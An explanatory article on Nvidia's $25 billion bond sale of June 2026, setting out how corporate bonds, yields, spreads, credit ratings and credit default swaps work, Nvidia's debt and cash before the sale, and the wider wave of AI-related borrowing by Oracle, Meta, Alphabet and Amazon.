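# Nvidia's $25 billion bond sale of June 2026

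## How a company borrows by selling bonds

On 15 June 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold $25 billion of bonds. The sale was its first since 2021 and came in seven parts, the last due for repayment in 2056, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to raise $25b in first corporate bond sale in five years* (2026). Investors placed roughly $85 billion of orders (Mealha, *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021*, 2026), more than three times what Nvidia sold.

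*What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a bulletin for small investors from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes a bond as "a debt obligation, like an IOU". Investors lend the company a sum called the principal. The company pays them interest at a fixed yearly rate, the coupon, and returns the principal on a set date, the maturity. A company that sells $1 billion of ten-year bonds with a 5% coupon pays $50 million in interest each year, usually in two equal installments, and repays the $1 billion at the end of the tenth year. Investors can sell their bonds to someone else before maturity, so a company can borrow for thirty years from people who don't want to lend for that long.

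Bondholders receive only the coupon and the principal, however well the company does. In exchange, the company must make those payments even in bad years, whereas it can cut shareholders' dividends at any time. Bondholders therefore gain little from the company's growth, though they can lose a lot if it fails.

Big borrowers usually split a sale into tranches, each with its own maturity and coupon. A company might sell $400 million of three-year bonds at 4.5% and $600 million of thirty-year bonds at 5.5% on the same day. An insurer with claims to pay decades from now wants the long bonds, and a fund with cash to invest for a few years wants the short ones, so the split attracts more buyers. It also spreads out the company's repayment dates. Lawyers often write "notes" where the press writes "bonds", and for Nvidia's debt the two words mean the same thing. Davis Polk (2026), the law firm that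 advised the banks on the sale, lists it as a "senior notes offering".

### Price, yield and spread

The coupon on an ordinary bond is fixed when the bond is sold, so the bond's price changes when interest rates do. For example, a $1,000 bond with a 5% coupon pays $50 once a year. If market yields on similar bonds rise to 6%, a new $1,000 bond will pay $60 a year, and nobody will pay $1,000 for the old one. Its price falls until the discount makes up for the missing $10 a year.

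How big that discount is depends on how many years of missing $10 payments lie ahead. Money due later is worth less than money in hand, so each future payment has to shrink by 6% for every year of waiting. With ten years left, the sum is

50/1.06 + 50/1.06² + … + 1,050/1.06¹⁰ ≈ 926

and the bond sells for about $926. With thirty years left, the same sum runs to thirty terms and comes to about $862. The table adds the opposite case, a fall in yields to 4%.

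| Market yield | Price with ten years left | Price with thirty years left |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1,081 | $1,173 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 6% | $926 | $862 |

The left-hand column shows the yield to maturity, which is the yearly return to someone who buys the bond at today's price and holds it until it matures. It counts both the coupons and any gain or loss from the difference between the price and the principal. Price and yield are two ways to quote the same bond, and when one rises, the other falls.

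Traders call this sensitivity duration. *Brush Up on Bonds*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, says that as a rule of thumb, when rates rise by one percentage point, a bond's price falls by a percentage equal to its duration. The ten-year bond above starts with a duration of about 7.7 and the thirty-year bond with about 15.4. The actual falls are smaller, at 7.4% and 13.8%, because the rule treats the curved relationship between prices and rates as a straight line, but it is close enough for most purposes.

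A bond with a lower coupon is more sensitive to changes in yields, according to the SEC bulletin *Fixed Income Investments*. When yields rise from 5% to 6%, a ten-year bond with a 2% coupon loses about 8.2% of its value, compared with 7.4% for one with a 5% coupon. The lower-coupon bond loses more because more of its value comes from the final repayment, which is furthest away.

An investor who holds the bond to maturity still collects every coupon and the whole principal, provided the company pays, but misses the chance to lend that money at 6%.

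The yield on a company's bond has two parts. One is the yield on a US Treasury bond of similar maturity, which investors treat as the return on a loan with practically no risk of default. The other is the spread, the extra yield the company pays. Investors measure spreads in basis points, each worth one hundredth of a percentage point. If ten-year Treasuries yield 4% and the company's spread is 100 basis points, the company borrows at 5%. On $1 billion of debt, each basis point costs $100,000 a year.

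The spread reflects most of what investors think about the company. It compensates them for the risks of default and of being unable to sell quickly, since corporate bonds trade far less often than Treasuries. News about inflation or central banks moves the Treasury part of the yield. So a company's bonds can lose a tenth of their price in a year even if no one has changed their mind about the company. The spread is therefore a better guide than the price to whether investors' view of the company has changed.

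### What a lender can claim if the company fails

Some lenders take security. A bank that lends against a factory, for example, can seize it if the borrower stops paying. Large, strong companies mostly sell senior unsecured bonds instead. "Unsecured" means that the holders have a general claim on whatever the company has, rather than a claim on any particular asset. "Senior" means that they are repaid before junior (or subordinated) lenders. All lenders are repaid before shareholders.

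Suppose a company goes bankrupt with $5 billion of assets. It owes $1 billion to a bank, secured by a factory worth at least that much, and $8 billion to senior unsecured creditors. The bank is paid first. The remaining $4 billion has to cover $8 billion of claims, so the unsecured creditors get 50 cents on the dollar, and junior lenders and shareholders get nothing. According to the SEC's corporate bond bulletin, suppliers, customers and pensioners can also have claims that rank equal to or above those of bondholders. A company that has promised large sums to its suppliers therefore has more potential claimants than its bond debt alone would suggest.

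A bond's contract, called the indenture, can give lenders some protection through covenants, such as a limit on how much more the company can borrow. A trustee monitors compliance for the bondholders. Many bonds also let the company repay early, which it tends to do when interest rates have fallen and lenders would rather keep the old coupon.

### Credit ratings

Rating agencies publish opinions on how likely each borrower is to pay, which few investors have time to work out themselves. S&P Global Ratings (2025) uses a scale that runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC and CC to D, for default. A plus or minus sign marks finer steps from AA to CCC. Ratings from AAA to BBB-minus are investment grade, and those below are speculative grade, which sellers call "high yield". AA is the third-highest of the ten investment-grade ratings. S&P defines an AA borrower as one with a "very strong"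 capacity to meet its commitments, only slightly different from that of the highest-rated borrowers. Moody's, S&P's main rival, calls the equivalent rating Aa2.

Default records suggest that ratings do sort borrowers by risk. According to S&P Global Ratings, 0.91% of companies rated BBB have defaulted over three years, against 4.17% at BB, 12.41% at B and 45.67% at CCC or CC. Near the top of the scale, the differences almost disappear. S&P Global puts the five-year default rate at 0.34% for AAA companies, and Sheridan (2026), reviewing S&P's latest default study for the Australian bond broker FIIG, gives 0.41% for A-minus and 2.31% for BBB-minus. No company with an investment-grade rating defaulted in 2025, though one that defaulted had held such a rating the year before. A default here means a missed payment, and lenders often get part of their money back.

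An AA company is therefore unlikely to default within a few years, and its lenders have more reason to worry about a downgrade. When investors start to doubt a borrower, they demand a wider spread, which lowers the price of its existing bonds. Anyone who has to sell then takes a loss, even though the company has never missed a payment. The figures also cover only three or five years, a small part of the life of a thirty-year bond.

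Borrowers pay for their own credit ratings, and S&P acknowledges that no business model is immune from conflicts of interest. It says this arrangement lets it publish ratings to everyone free of charge, and that it keeps its sales staff separate from its analysts. S&P also says it does not audit the information it receives, so a rating's reliability depends on the accuracy of the borrower's accounts.

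S&P has two ways to warn that a rating may change. An outlook (positive, negative, stable or developing) gives the rating's likely direction over a period of up to two years for investment-grade borrowers. A CreditWatch listing is more urgent. S&P uses it when it needs more information to judge the current rating because of an event such as a merger or a regulator's action, or when it thinks a change is likely soon. It normally finishes the review within 90 days. "CreditWatch negative" means that S&P may lower the rating or leave it unchanged.

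### The day of the sale

A company hires banks as underwriters, which buy the bonds from it and resell them to investors. For a large sale, the banks form a syndicate. *Syndicate or Underwriting Syndicate*, a glossary entry from the National Association of Bond Lawyers, lists the reasons as sharing the risk, raising enough money to buy the whole issue and reaching more investors. The lead banks, or bookrunners, agree on a fee with the company beforehand, set as a percentage of the amount sold. On a $1 billion sale, a 0.4% fee would be $4 million.

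An investment-grade bond can go from announcement to trading within one day, while a company's first sale of shares may take weeks or months (Bessembinder, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020, *Syndicate Structure, Primary Allocations, and Secondary Market Outcomes in Corporate Bond Offerings*). Bond sales can be this fast because investors generally know the borrower already, and US rules allow a company to file most of the paperwork in advance and sell when it chooses.

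*Firms Response to Credit Supply* (Hotchkiss, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the timetable of one bond sale by Churchill Downs, a racecourse company with a credit rating well below investment grade. At 8:07 a.m. the company announced that it wanted to borrow $300 million for ten years. A call with investors began at 11:00, and two minutes later the banks proposed a yield between 4.75% and 5%. They stopped taking orders at 1:00 p.m. By 3:18 the company had increased the amount to $500 million and set the yield at 4.75%, the bottom of the range.

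When an investment-grade company sells bonds, its banks negotiate the spread with investors. Suppose a company wants to borrow $1 billion for ten years. In the morning, the banks tell investors to expect a spread of about 100 basis points, an opening offer called initial price talk. By noon, the order book, the running total of what investors have asked for, stands at $4 billion, so the banks cut the spread to 80 basis points. Some investors withdraw at the lower spread, and the book shrinks to $3.2 billion. That is still more than enough to sell all the bonds, so the banks fix the spread at 80. With ten-year Treasuries at 4%, the company borrows at 4.8% instead of 5% and saves $2 million a year.

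The invented example is close to typical. Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao (2026) studied 2,955 investment-grade bonds from October 2019 to December 2023 in *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds*. On average, the spread fell from 159 basis points to 134, and the order book peaked at 4.4 times the amount on sale before shrinking by 18.6% by value. So it matters whether a published order-book figure is the peak or the final one.

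Orders worth several times the sale are therefore common, and the banks plan for them. They open with a higher spread than they expect to end on, because extra orders protect the sale if some buyers drop out. *Lifting the Veil* (Wang, 2021) found that the spread narrows partly because of what the banks learn from investors during the day, and partly for reasons unrelated to new information. Some orders are probably padded too, since a fund that expects to get a third of its order has a good reason to ask for three times what it wants. The total of such orders is larger than the amount investors would have bought at the final price.

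Strong demand also lets the company borrow more, though most companies don't. In the 2023 study by Hotchkiss, Sun and colleagues, which covered US sales from 1995 to 2018, companies enlarged 11.7% of investment-grade bond sales during the day, by a third on average. Even when orders passed 4.5 times the amount on offer, only 16% of borrowers enlarged the sale, and those rated A or above responded least to unexpectedly strong demand. In the 2026 study, investors in larger sales were less responsive to yield, so a borrower making a larger sale has to add more spread to raise orders by a given percentage.

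The bookrunners then allocate the bonds while the company observes. They don't have to cut every order by the same proportion, and companies often prefer buyers who are likely to keep the bonds. Bessembinder and colleagues found a median of 91 investors per sale, with a median allotment of $6.7 million in investment-grade deals. The banks aim for a price that rises slightly once trading starts, enough to please the buyers but not so much that the company has clearly paid too high a rate. In the 2026 study, the average company gave up about $2 million through this price rise on a sale of $859 million. If demand looks weak, the banks can also promise investors slightly more bonds than the company is issuing and buy the difference back in the market, which supports the price in the first days.

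### Credit default swaps

Once the bonds are trading, their spread gives a running measure of how risky investors think the company is. Credit default swaps, which work much like insurance on a borrower, give another. The buyer of a swap pays a fee, usually every quarter, for a fixed term that is most often five years. If the borrower defaults in that time, the seller covers the loss on an agreed amount of the borrower's debt. The buyer does not have to own any of the bonds, so a swap can protect a lender or be a bet against the company.

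Dealers quote the price in basis points per year, like a spread. At 50 basis points, protection on $10 million of debt costs $50,000 a year. If the company defaults and its bonds are then worth 50 cents on the dollar, as in the bankruptcy above, the seller pays $5 million. Many contracts carry a standard fee, and the two sides settle the difference between that fee and the quoted price with a payment at the start.

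The CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, explains that the price of protection depends on the hazard rate, the chance that a borrower which has not yet defaulted will do so. As a rough estimate, if lenders would lose half their money in a default, a fee of 0.5% a year just covers a 1% yearly chance of default, and a fee of 1% (100 basis points) covers a 2% chance. The true chances are probably lower, since sellers want some profit for taking the risk. The price of protection on a strong company can therefore double in a week while default remains very unlikely.

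## Nvidia's debt and cash before June 2026

Nvidia sold ordinary bonds three times before 2026, raising $12 billion in all. By April 2026 it had repaid $3.5 billion of that. It still owed $8.5 billion and held almost six times as much in cash and debt securities.

### The bond sales of 2016, 2020 and 2021

In September 2016 Nvidia mainly made graphics chips for video games. S&P rated it BBB-minus, the lowest investment-grade rating, and Moody's rated it two steps higher, at Baa1. According to Nvidia's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2016), the company borrowed $1 billion for five years at a coupon of 2.20% and $1 billion for ten years at 3.20%. In an announcement reprinted by the hardware site HardOCP News (2016), Nvidia said it would put some of the money toward repaying older convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares, and use the rest for general purposes "such as dividend payments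 or share repurchases". When Nvidia (2013) sold $1.3 billion of convertible notes, it had also planned to return most of the money to shareholders. Nvidia therefore had a history of borrowing while paying out cash to shareholders before 2026.

The second sale came on 26 March 2020, in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Nvidia's *Prospectus Supplement* (2020) warned investors that the virus could badly damage its business, but the company still borrowed $5 billion, some of it for forty years. The four tranches were:

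- $1.5 billion due in 2030 at 2.85%
- $1 billion due in 2040 at 3.50%
- $2 billion due in 2050 at 3.50%
- $500 million due in 2060 at 3.70%

Nvidia said it would use the money for "general corporate purposes", which could include repaying debt. Companies use this phrase when they don't want to commit to a specific use, and Nvidia used it again in June 2021.

That third sale raised another $5 billion, in four tranches of $1.25 billion each. Nvidia's *Transaction Overview* (2021) lists coupons of 0.309% for the two-year tranche, 0.584% for the three-year, 1.55% for the seven-year and 2.00% for the ten-year. Interest rates were near record lows, and the two-year tranche cost Nvidia less than $4 million a year in interest.

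Nvidia could borrow more cheaply in 2021 than in 2016 mainly because investors had come to see it as a safer borrower. The yield on its new ten-year bonds fell from 3.22% to 2.05% between the two sales, a drop of about 118 basis points. Lower Treasury yields accounted for only about 23 basis points of that drop. The other 95 came from the spread over Treasuries, which narrowed from 150 basis points to 55.

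By June 2021 Moody's rated Nvidia A2 and S&P rated it A-minus, and both kept raising their ratings as sales of AI chips grew. In March 2025 Moody's raised its rating from Aa3 to Aa2, citing Nvidia's lead in AI infrastructure, growth prospects and finances, according to Investing.com's *Moody's lifts NVIDIA stock rating to Aa2, maintains positive outlook* (2025).

S&P raised Nvidia's credit rating from AA-minus to AA on 11 June 2026, the date given in Akrostec's *Catalyst Event* (2026), an entry in a list of market events. The upgrade came four days before the bond sale and put Nvidia seven steps above its 2016 S&P rating. Asianet Newsable's *AI boom to drive NVDA higher* reports that S&P expected Nvidia's free cash flow to grow from $97 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, to $276 billion two years later. S&P also named two risks. Nvidia depends on one manufacturer, TSMC of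 Taiwan, and its customers' spending on AI depends partly on their ability to raise money from investors.

### The seven notes still outstanding

Three of the ten tranches, the five-year notes from 2016 and the two shortest-term notes from 2021, had matured by 2026. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the SEC, lists the other seven as of 26 April 2026.

| Maturity date | Amount | Coupon | Year of sale |
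|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2026 | $1.00 billion | 3.20% | 2016 |
| 15 June 2028 | $1.25 billion | 1.55% | 2021 |
| 1 April 2030 | $1.50 billion | 2.85% | 2020 |
| 15 June 2031 | $1.25 billion | 2.00% | 2021 |
| 1 April 2040 | $1.00 billion | 3.50% | 2020 |
| 1 April 2050 | $2.00 billion | 3.50% | 2020 |
| 1 April 2060 | $0.50 billion | 3.70% | 2020 |

Nvidia pays about $243 million a year in interest on these notes, at an average rate of just under 2.9%. It earned more than twice that amount in interest in the April quarter alone.

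Nvidia put the market value of the seven notes at $7.4 billion, about 13% less than the $8.5 billion it owed. Its credit ratings had only risen since it sold them, so the discount almost certainly reflects the rise in Treasury yields since 2020 and 2021. Nvidia had little to gain from repaying the longer notes early, because it could no longer borrow at close to 2% or 3% and would have had to pay holders a premium. But the original terms of the $1 billion note due in September 2026 allowed Nvidia to repay it at face value from 16 June 2026, the day after it sold the new bonds.

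Holders of the older notes had little power to stop Nvidia from borrowing more. The covenants on the 2020 notes restrict mergers, the pledging of assets as security, and the sale and leaseback of property, but they don't limit Nvidia's total debt. Nvidia must offer to buy the notes back at 101% of their face value if someone takes the company over and both Moody's and S&P then cut the notes to below investment grade, but new borrowing alone does not trigger this requirement. New unsecured bonds rank equally with the old ones, so the older holders would share with the new holders in a bankruptcy. The older holders would also rank behind the creditors of Nvidia's subsidiaries, who have first claim on the subsidiaries' assets.

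### The commercial paper program

Besides issuing bonds, Nvidia could borrow by selling commercial paper to investors. Commercial paper is unsecured debt that usually comes due within a few days to nine months. Companies often use it to cover the gap between paying their bills and collecting from customers. Under a commercial paper program, a company can sell the paper whenever it likes, up to a fixed total.

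Nvidia raised the limit on its commercial paper program from $575 million to $25.0 billion in January 2026, according to the debt note in its annual report, available at edgar.tools (2026). The new limit matches the size of the bond sale, but Nvidia set it five months earlier. In *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of the same report, the company said it would "continue to evaluate issuing commercial paper" as part of managing its cash.

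Nvidia had issued none by 26 April 2026. Using the whole program would have roughly quadrupled its debt, to $33.5 billion. The larger limit therefore suggests that Nvidia was preparing for the possibility of borrowing much more well before June, though a company may set up such a program and never use it.

### How much cash Nvidia had

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so the three months to 26 April 2026 were the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Revenue was $81.6 billion, 85% more than a year earlier, and $75.2 billion of it came from data centers.

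Reports of Nvidia's cash at the end of that quarter differ widely because they count different things. *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* (2026), from the Pakistani business publication Profit, gives $13.24 billion. That figure is correct, but it covers only bank deposits and investments that Nvidia could turn into cash almost immediately. Readers who see it next to a $25 billion bond sale could easily think the company was short of money.

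Nvidia also had $37.1 billion of marketable debt securities. More than half were US Treasuries, and most of the rest were bonds of highly rated companies. All were due within five years, and Nvidia could sell them quickly at close to their stated value. Adding these to the $13.2 billion gives $50.3 billion, the fairest figure for Nvidia's cash. Subtracting its debt leaves about $42 billion.

Nvidia held a further $30.2 billion in marketable shares of other companies. Including these brings the total to $80.6 billion, but shares are a much less dependable reserve. Their value can change quickly, and Nvidia reported that $27.4 billion of its investments in listed companies were under short-term lock-ups, agreements not to sell before a certain date. It separately counted another $8.9 billion of listed shares under longer lock-ups. Nvidia estimated that a 10% fall in share prices would reduce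 the value of all its listed holdings by $3.9 billion.

Nvidia changed how it counts its cash. The total in its annual report, $62.6 billion for January 2026, included $12.9 billion of shares. The main total in the April report, $50.3 billion, leaves shares out. Without shares, the total rose slightly from $49.7 billion in January, so the apparent drop of $12 billion comes from the change in method.

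### Where the cash went

Nvidia's operations brought in $50.3 billion of cash during the quarter. (This almost exactly matches its savings by coincidence.) Net profit was higher, at $58.3 billion, but it included $15.9 billion of gains on Nvidia's stakes in other companies. Nearly all of those gains came from revaluing stakes that Nvidia still owned, which brings in no cash.

In its results release, Nvidia (2026) calculates free cash flow by subtracting spending on property, equipment and intangible assets such as patents from its operating cash flow. This spending was only $1.8 billion, because other companies make Nvidia's chips, and free cash flow was $48.6 billion. At that rate, Nvidia could have paid off all seven notes with about sixteen days' free cash flow.

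The figure makes the quarter look somewhat better than it was, because Nvidia made no federal income tax payments in those three months and had two payments due in the next three. The tax it owed in the short term rose from $2.7 billion to $10.6 billion, so it already owed about $8 billion of the cash it took in to tax authorities.

Free cash flow also excludes spending on shares, whether the company's own or other companies'. These purchases were by far Nvidia's largest uses of cash, as the full list of payments shows.

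| Cash in the quarter to 26 April 2026 | Billions |
|---|---|
| From operations | +$50.3 |
| From securities that matured or that Nvidia sold | +$2.0 |
| From employees buying shares | +$0.5 |
| Buybacks of Nvidia's own shares | −$19.3 |
| Stakes in private companies and infrastructure funds | −$18.6 |
| Marketable shares and debt securities | −$8.0 |
| Taxes on employees' share awards | −$2.1 |
| Property, equipment and intangible assets | −$1.8 |
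| Dividends | −$0.2 |
| Acquisitions and other | −$0.2 |
| **Change in cash** | **+$2.6** |

Almost all of the $8.0 billion that Nvidia spent on marketable securities must have gone into shares of listed companies rather than Treasuries, which would have been a form of saving. Nvidia's holdings of debt securities shrank by about $2 billion over the quarter, roughly the amount that matured or that it sold, so it can have bought very few new ones. Including the shares, Nvidia spent between $26 billion and $27 billion on stakes in other businesses, more than it spent on buybacks.

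Nvidia's large investments in private companies were recent. It put only $0.6 billion into them in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Its investments in private companies and infrastructure funds reached $17.5 billion for the full year, and another $18.6 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Some of these businesses develop AI models and use Nvidia's chips, directly or through cloud companies. Nvidia warned in its annual report that many of the stakes would be hard to sell and that some of the companies might never make a profit.

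Cash had grown just as slowly over the previous year, fiscal 2026, rising by $2.0 billion. Operations brought in $102.7 billion that year, and Nvidia spent $40.4 billion on buybacks and added to its other savings.

By the end of April, Nvidia had agreed to invest another $27 billion in other companies, subject to conditions, and expected to pay it by January 2027. It had also committed to pay its suppliers $119 billion, of which $95 billion was due by then. Neither amount counts as debt on the balance sheet. The supply commitments are partly an ordinary cost of growth, since Nvidia expects to sell what it makes from those parts, but it has to pay many suppliers even if its customers stop buying.

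### The dividend and buyback decisions of May 2026

On 18 May 2026 Nvidia's board approved another $80 billion of buybacks, with no end date. Nvidia still had $38.5 billion left from earlier approvals at the end of April, so the total came to $118.5 billion. That would last about a year and a half at the pace of the April quarter. Nvidia doesn't have to use these approvals and can suspend buybacks at any time.

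The board also raised the quarterly dividend from $0.01 to $0.25 a share. The dividend had been small for years, and cost $243 million in the April quarter. With 24.2 billion shares outstanding, the new one costs about $6 billion a quarter, or $24 billion a year. The board can legally cut it, but companies usually avoid doing so because shareholders tend to see a cut as a sign of trouble. This makes the dividend harder to reverse in practice than the buybacks.

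Nvidia scheduled the first dividend at the new rate for 26 June, eleven days after the bond sale. If it had paid that dividend in the April quarter and changed nothing else, its cash would have fallen by about $3.2 billion instead of rising by $2.6 billion. It could easily have covered that shortfall from its savings or by buying back fewer shares. It also expected revenue to rise to about $91 billion in the July quarter.

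## The rise in AI borrowing, September 2025 to June 2026

By the time Nvidia sold its bonds, some of its biggest customers, which investors call hyperscalers, had been borrowing heavily for nine months. Hyperscalers run the largest data centers. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the owner of Facebook), and many lists also include Oracle, a database company that now rents out computing power for AI. These companies had long paid for data centers with cash from their businesses, but by 2025 their spending was growing much faster than that cash.

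### Spending catches up with cash flow

The hyperscalers' capital spending, largely on data centers and their chips, rose from $154 billion in 2023 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Their operating cash flow grew more slowly, from $378 billion in 2023 to an expected $577 billion in 2025, according to Bank of America figures for the five companies reported by Fortune (2025). On these figures, capital spending rose from about 41% of operating cash flow to 72%.

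Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted growth rates to the five companies' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, spending as a share of cash flow grows by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23, or about 1.38, each year. Starting from 72% in 2025, the share for 2026 would be

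72% × 1.38 ≈ 99%

Goldman Sachs reached almost the same figure from analysts' forecasts. In a note quoted in Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026), the bank put the hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending at $770 billion, "equivalent to 100% of cash flows from operations". Epoch AI warns that its figures only project past trends forward, and that AI could bring in cash faster than before.

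The companies differed widely in how much of their operating cash flow they spent on property and equipment. Amazon spent 72% in 2024 and 94% in 2025 (Amazon, 2026), while Meta spent 43% and 62% (Meta, 2026). Figures that executives gave in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) imply 55% for 2025. Oracle was already spending far more than its operations brought in, and The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026) reports that it planned to spend even more.

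| Company and year | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Share of cash flow | Plan for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | $164.7 billion | $91.4 billion | 55% | $175–185 billion |
| Meta, 2025 | $115.8 billion | $72.2 billion | 62% | $115–135 billion |
| Amazon, 2025 | $139.5 billion | $131.8 billion | 94% | About $200 billion |
| Oracle, year to May 2026 | $32.0 billion | $55.7 billion | 174% | Up to $95 billion |

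Alphabet, Meta and Amazon announced their 2026 spending plans in late January and early February. The three plans total about $505 billion, using the midpoint of each range. That exceeded the roughly $485 billion that analysts had forecast in January for all five companies combined, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra in *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*. By July the five-company forecast had risen to about $730 billion.

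Microsoft had more room than the others to fund its spending from cash flow. Its capital spending in the last quarter of 2025 was $37.5 billion, slightly above its operating cash flow of $35.8 billion, but the spending figure includes finance leases, which take little cash when a company signs them. If Epoch AI's trends continued, Microsoft's cash spending would not exceed its operating cash flow until 2028.

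All five companies were still making large profits. A company pays for a server when it buys it, but spreads the cost over the server's working life when it calculates profit. In the year to March 2026, Amazon (2026) spent $151.0 billion on property and equipment but deducted only $70.4 billion of depreciation and similar costs from its profit. It reported a net profit of $90.8 billion and free cash flow of $1.2 billion. The profit also included large non-cash gains on its stake in the AI developer Anthropic.

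### The first large sales, September to November 2025

Oracle went first, raising $18 billion from bonds in September 2025 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Oracle to Raise Up to $50 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

Meta followed at the end of October with an offering of up to $30 billion. It received $29.9 billion after costs, and its long-term debt doubled to $58.7 billion. Meta's free cash flow for the year was $43.6 billion, so it could pay for its data centers without borrowing. But it also spent about $68 billion on other things:

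- $26.2 billion on buybacks
- $18.4 billion on taxes tied to employees' share awards
- $18.3 billion on stakes in private companies
- $5.3 billion on dividends

Meta ended 2025 with $81.6 billion of cash and securities, but would have had about $52 billion without the bonds. It planned to raise its capital spending by at least $43 billion in 2026, and it bought back no shares in the last quarter of 2025.

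In November 2025 Alphabet raised $24.8 billion for "general corporate purposes" (Alphabet, 2026), the same broad phrase Nvidia used in 2020 and 2021. Alphabet held $126.8 billion in cash and securities at the end of the year, so it had no urgent need for the money either. Its long-term debt still rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during 2025, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*, a note from an Australian investment firm. Amazon also raised $14.9 billion in November.

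The four companies had borrowed almost $88 billion in about three months. Bank of America's analysts thought the hyperscalers could still cover their near-term capital spending with cash and were borrowing to stay financially flexible and lower their cost of capital. That explanation fits Alphabet and Meta well but fits Oracle badly, since Oracle was already spending more than its operations brought in.

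### Oracle's $25 billion sale and the "up to $50 billion" plan

Oracle's capital spending rose from 47% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2022 to 174% in fiscal 2026, which ended in May 2026. Its free cash flow in fiscal 2026 was minus $23.7 billion. Oracle had to raise money from investors to keep building at that rate.

For weeks before February 2026, Oracle's bonds traded "like junk" (speculative-grade debt), according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). Oracle still had an investment-grade rating, so investors treated it as a riskier borrower than the rating agencies did. Investors worried that its AI data centers would take years to pay off, if they ever did.

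On 1 February, Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the calendar year to pay for data centers for customers that had already signed contracts, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia. About half would come from a single bond sale, and Oracle said it did not expect to sell any more bonds that year. The other half would come from selling preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones, and from selling up to $20 billion of new ordinary shares gradually at the market price (an at-the-market program).

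Bondholders like a company to sell shares because shareholders take losses first. Suppose a company with no other assets or debts spends $50 billion on data centers. If it borrows the whole amount, any fall in the data centers' value leaves it owing more than its assets are worth. If it borrows $25 billion and raises the rest from shareholders, the data centers can lose half their value before lenders face a loss. The drawback for existing shareholders is that they then own a smaller part of the company.

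The next day Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds to record demand, and its existing bonds gained for most of the day. Its shares also rose for much of the day but closed down 2.5%, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026). The share issue may not have been the only reason for the fall, as the Wall Street Journal had reported that weekend that Nvidia might back away from a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, one of Oracle's main customers. Oracle responded that it was "highly confident" OpenAI could raise the money to meet its commitments.

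The "up to $50 billion" was therefore a total for bonds and shares, and only about half of it was debt. Readers can easily confuse it with the amount Oracle raised in fiscal 2026 or the figure in its new plan for fiscal 2027, both of which Oracle (2026) published with its annual results on 10 June.

| Figure | Period | Debt | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45–50 billion, planned in February | Calendar 2026 | About half, all sold in February | About half |
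| $48 billion, raised | June 2025 to May 2026 | $43 billion | $5 billion |
| About $40 billion, planned in June | June 2026 to May 2027 | Not specified | Includes the $20 billion program from February |

The $43 billion of debt matches the bond sales of September ($18 billion) and February ($25 billion). The June plan was separate from the first, but both included the $20 billion share program, so adding the $50 billion and $40 billion totals would count it twice. Oracle repeated that it expected to issue no more debt in calendar 2026. It would therefore not sell any new bonds under the June plan until at least 2027, and these would total about $20 billion if it sold all the shares.

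By the end of May, Oracle had sold all the bonds in its February plan but had raised only about $5 billion from shareholders. The investors who bought the bonds in February were relying mostly on share sales that had not yet happened.

Oracle also spent more than it had planned in fiscal 2026, $55.7 billion instead of $50 billion. It expected to spend up to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, of which customers would repay up to $25 billion. If operating cash flow stayed near $32 billion, Oracle would be about $38 billion short of the remaining $70 billion, close to the $40 billion it planned to raise. Its interest bill was $1.4 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, 47% more than a year earlier.

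Oracle's signed contracts for $638 billion of future revenue, more than nine times its revenue for the year, gave its lenders some protection. Some customers had also paid in advance for their chips or supplied the chips themselves, which covered $75 billion of hardware and reduced what Oracle had to borrow. Beyond that, the lenders' protection depended on customers being able to pay, and OpenAI, one of those customers, needed to raise money itself.

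### Alphabet and Amazon borrow in more currencies

Alphabet sold another $20 billion of bonds in February, its largest sale in dollars, and received more than $100 billion of orders. It then sold bonds in five other currencies, including its first in yen. Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026) lists the hyperscalers' bond sales from the start of the year to 26 June. Meta and Oracle each sold $25 billion, all in dollars, and Microsoft sold none. The table gives Amazon's and Alphabet's sales, in billions of each currency.

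| Currency | Amazon | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| US dollars | 37.0 | 20.0 |
| Euros | 14.5 | 9.0 |
| Canadian dollars | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| Swiss francs | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Pounds | None | 5.5 |
| Yen | None | 576.5 |

The yen bonds were worth less than $4 billion, a small part of what Alphabet borrowed. Their main benefit was probably access to new lenders. A Japanese insurer that owes its customers yen has good reason to prefer yen bonds, and many funds limit how much they lend to any one company. A company that has already sold a lot of dollar bonds may therefore get a better price by selling bonds in another currency. More than a third of the hyperscalers' borrowing in the period was in currencies other than the dollar, a record amount.

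Amazon borrowed more than any other hyperscaler in the first half of 2026. It raised $53.4 billion of long-term debt between January and March. That is about the value of its dollar and euro bonds in the table, so its Canadian and Swiss bond sales probably came later.

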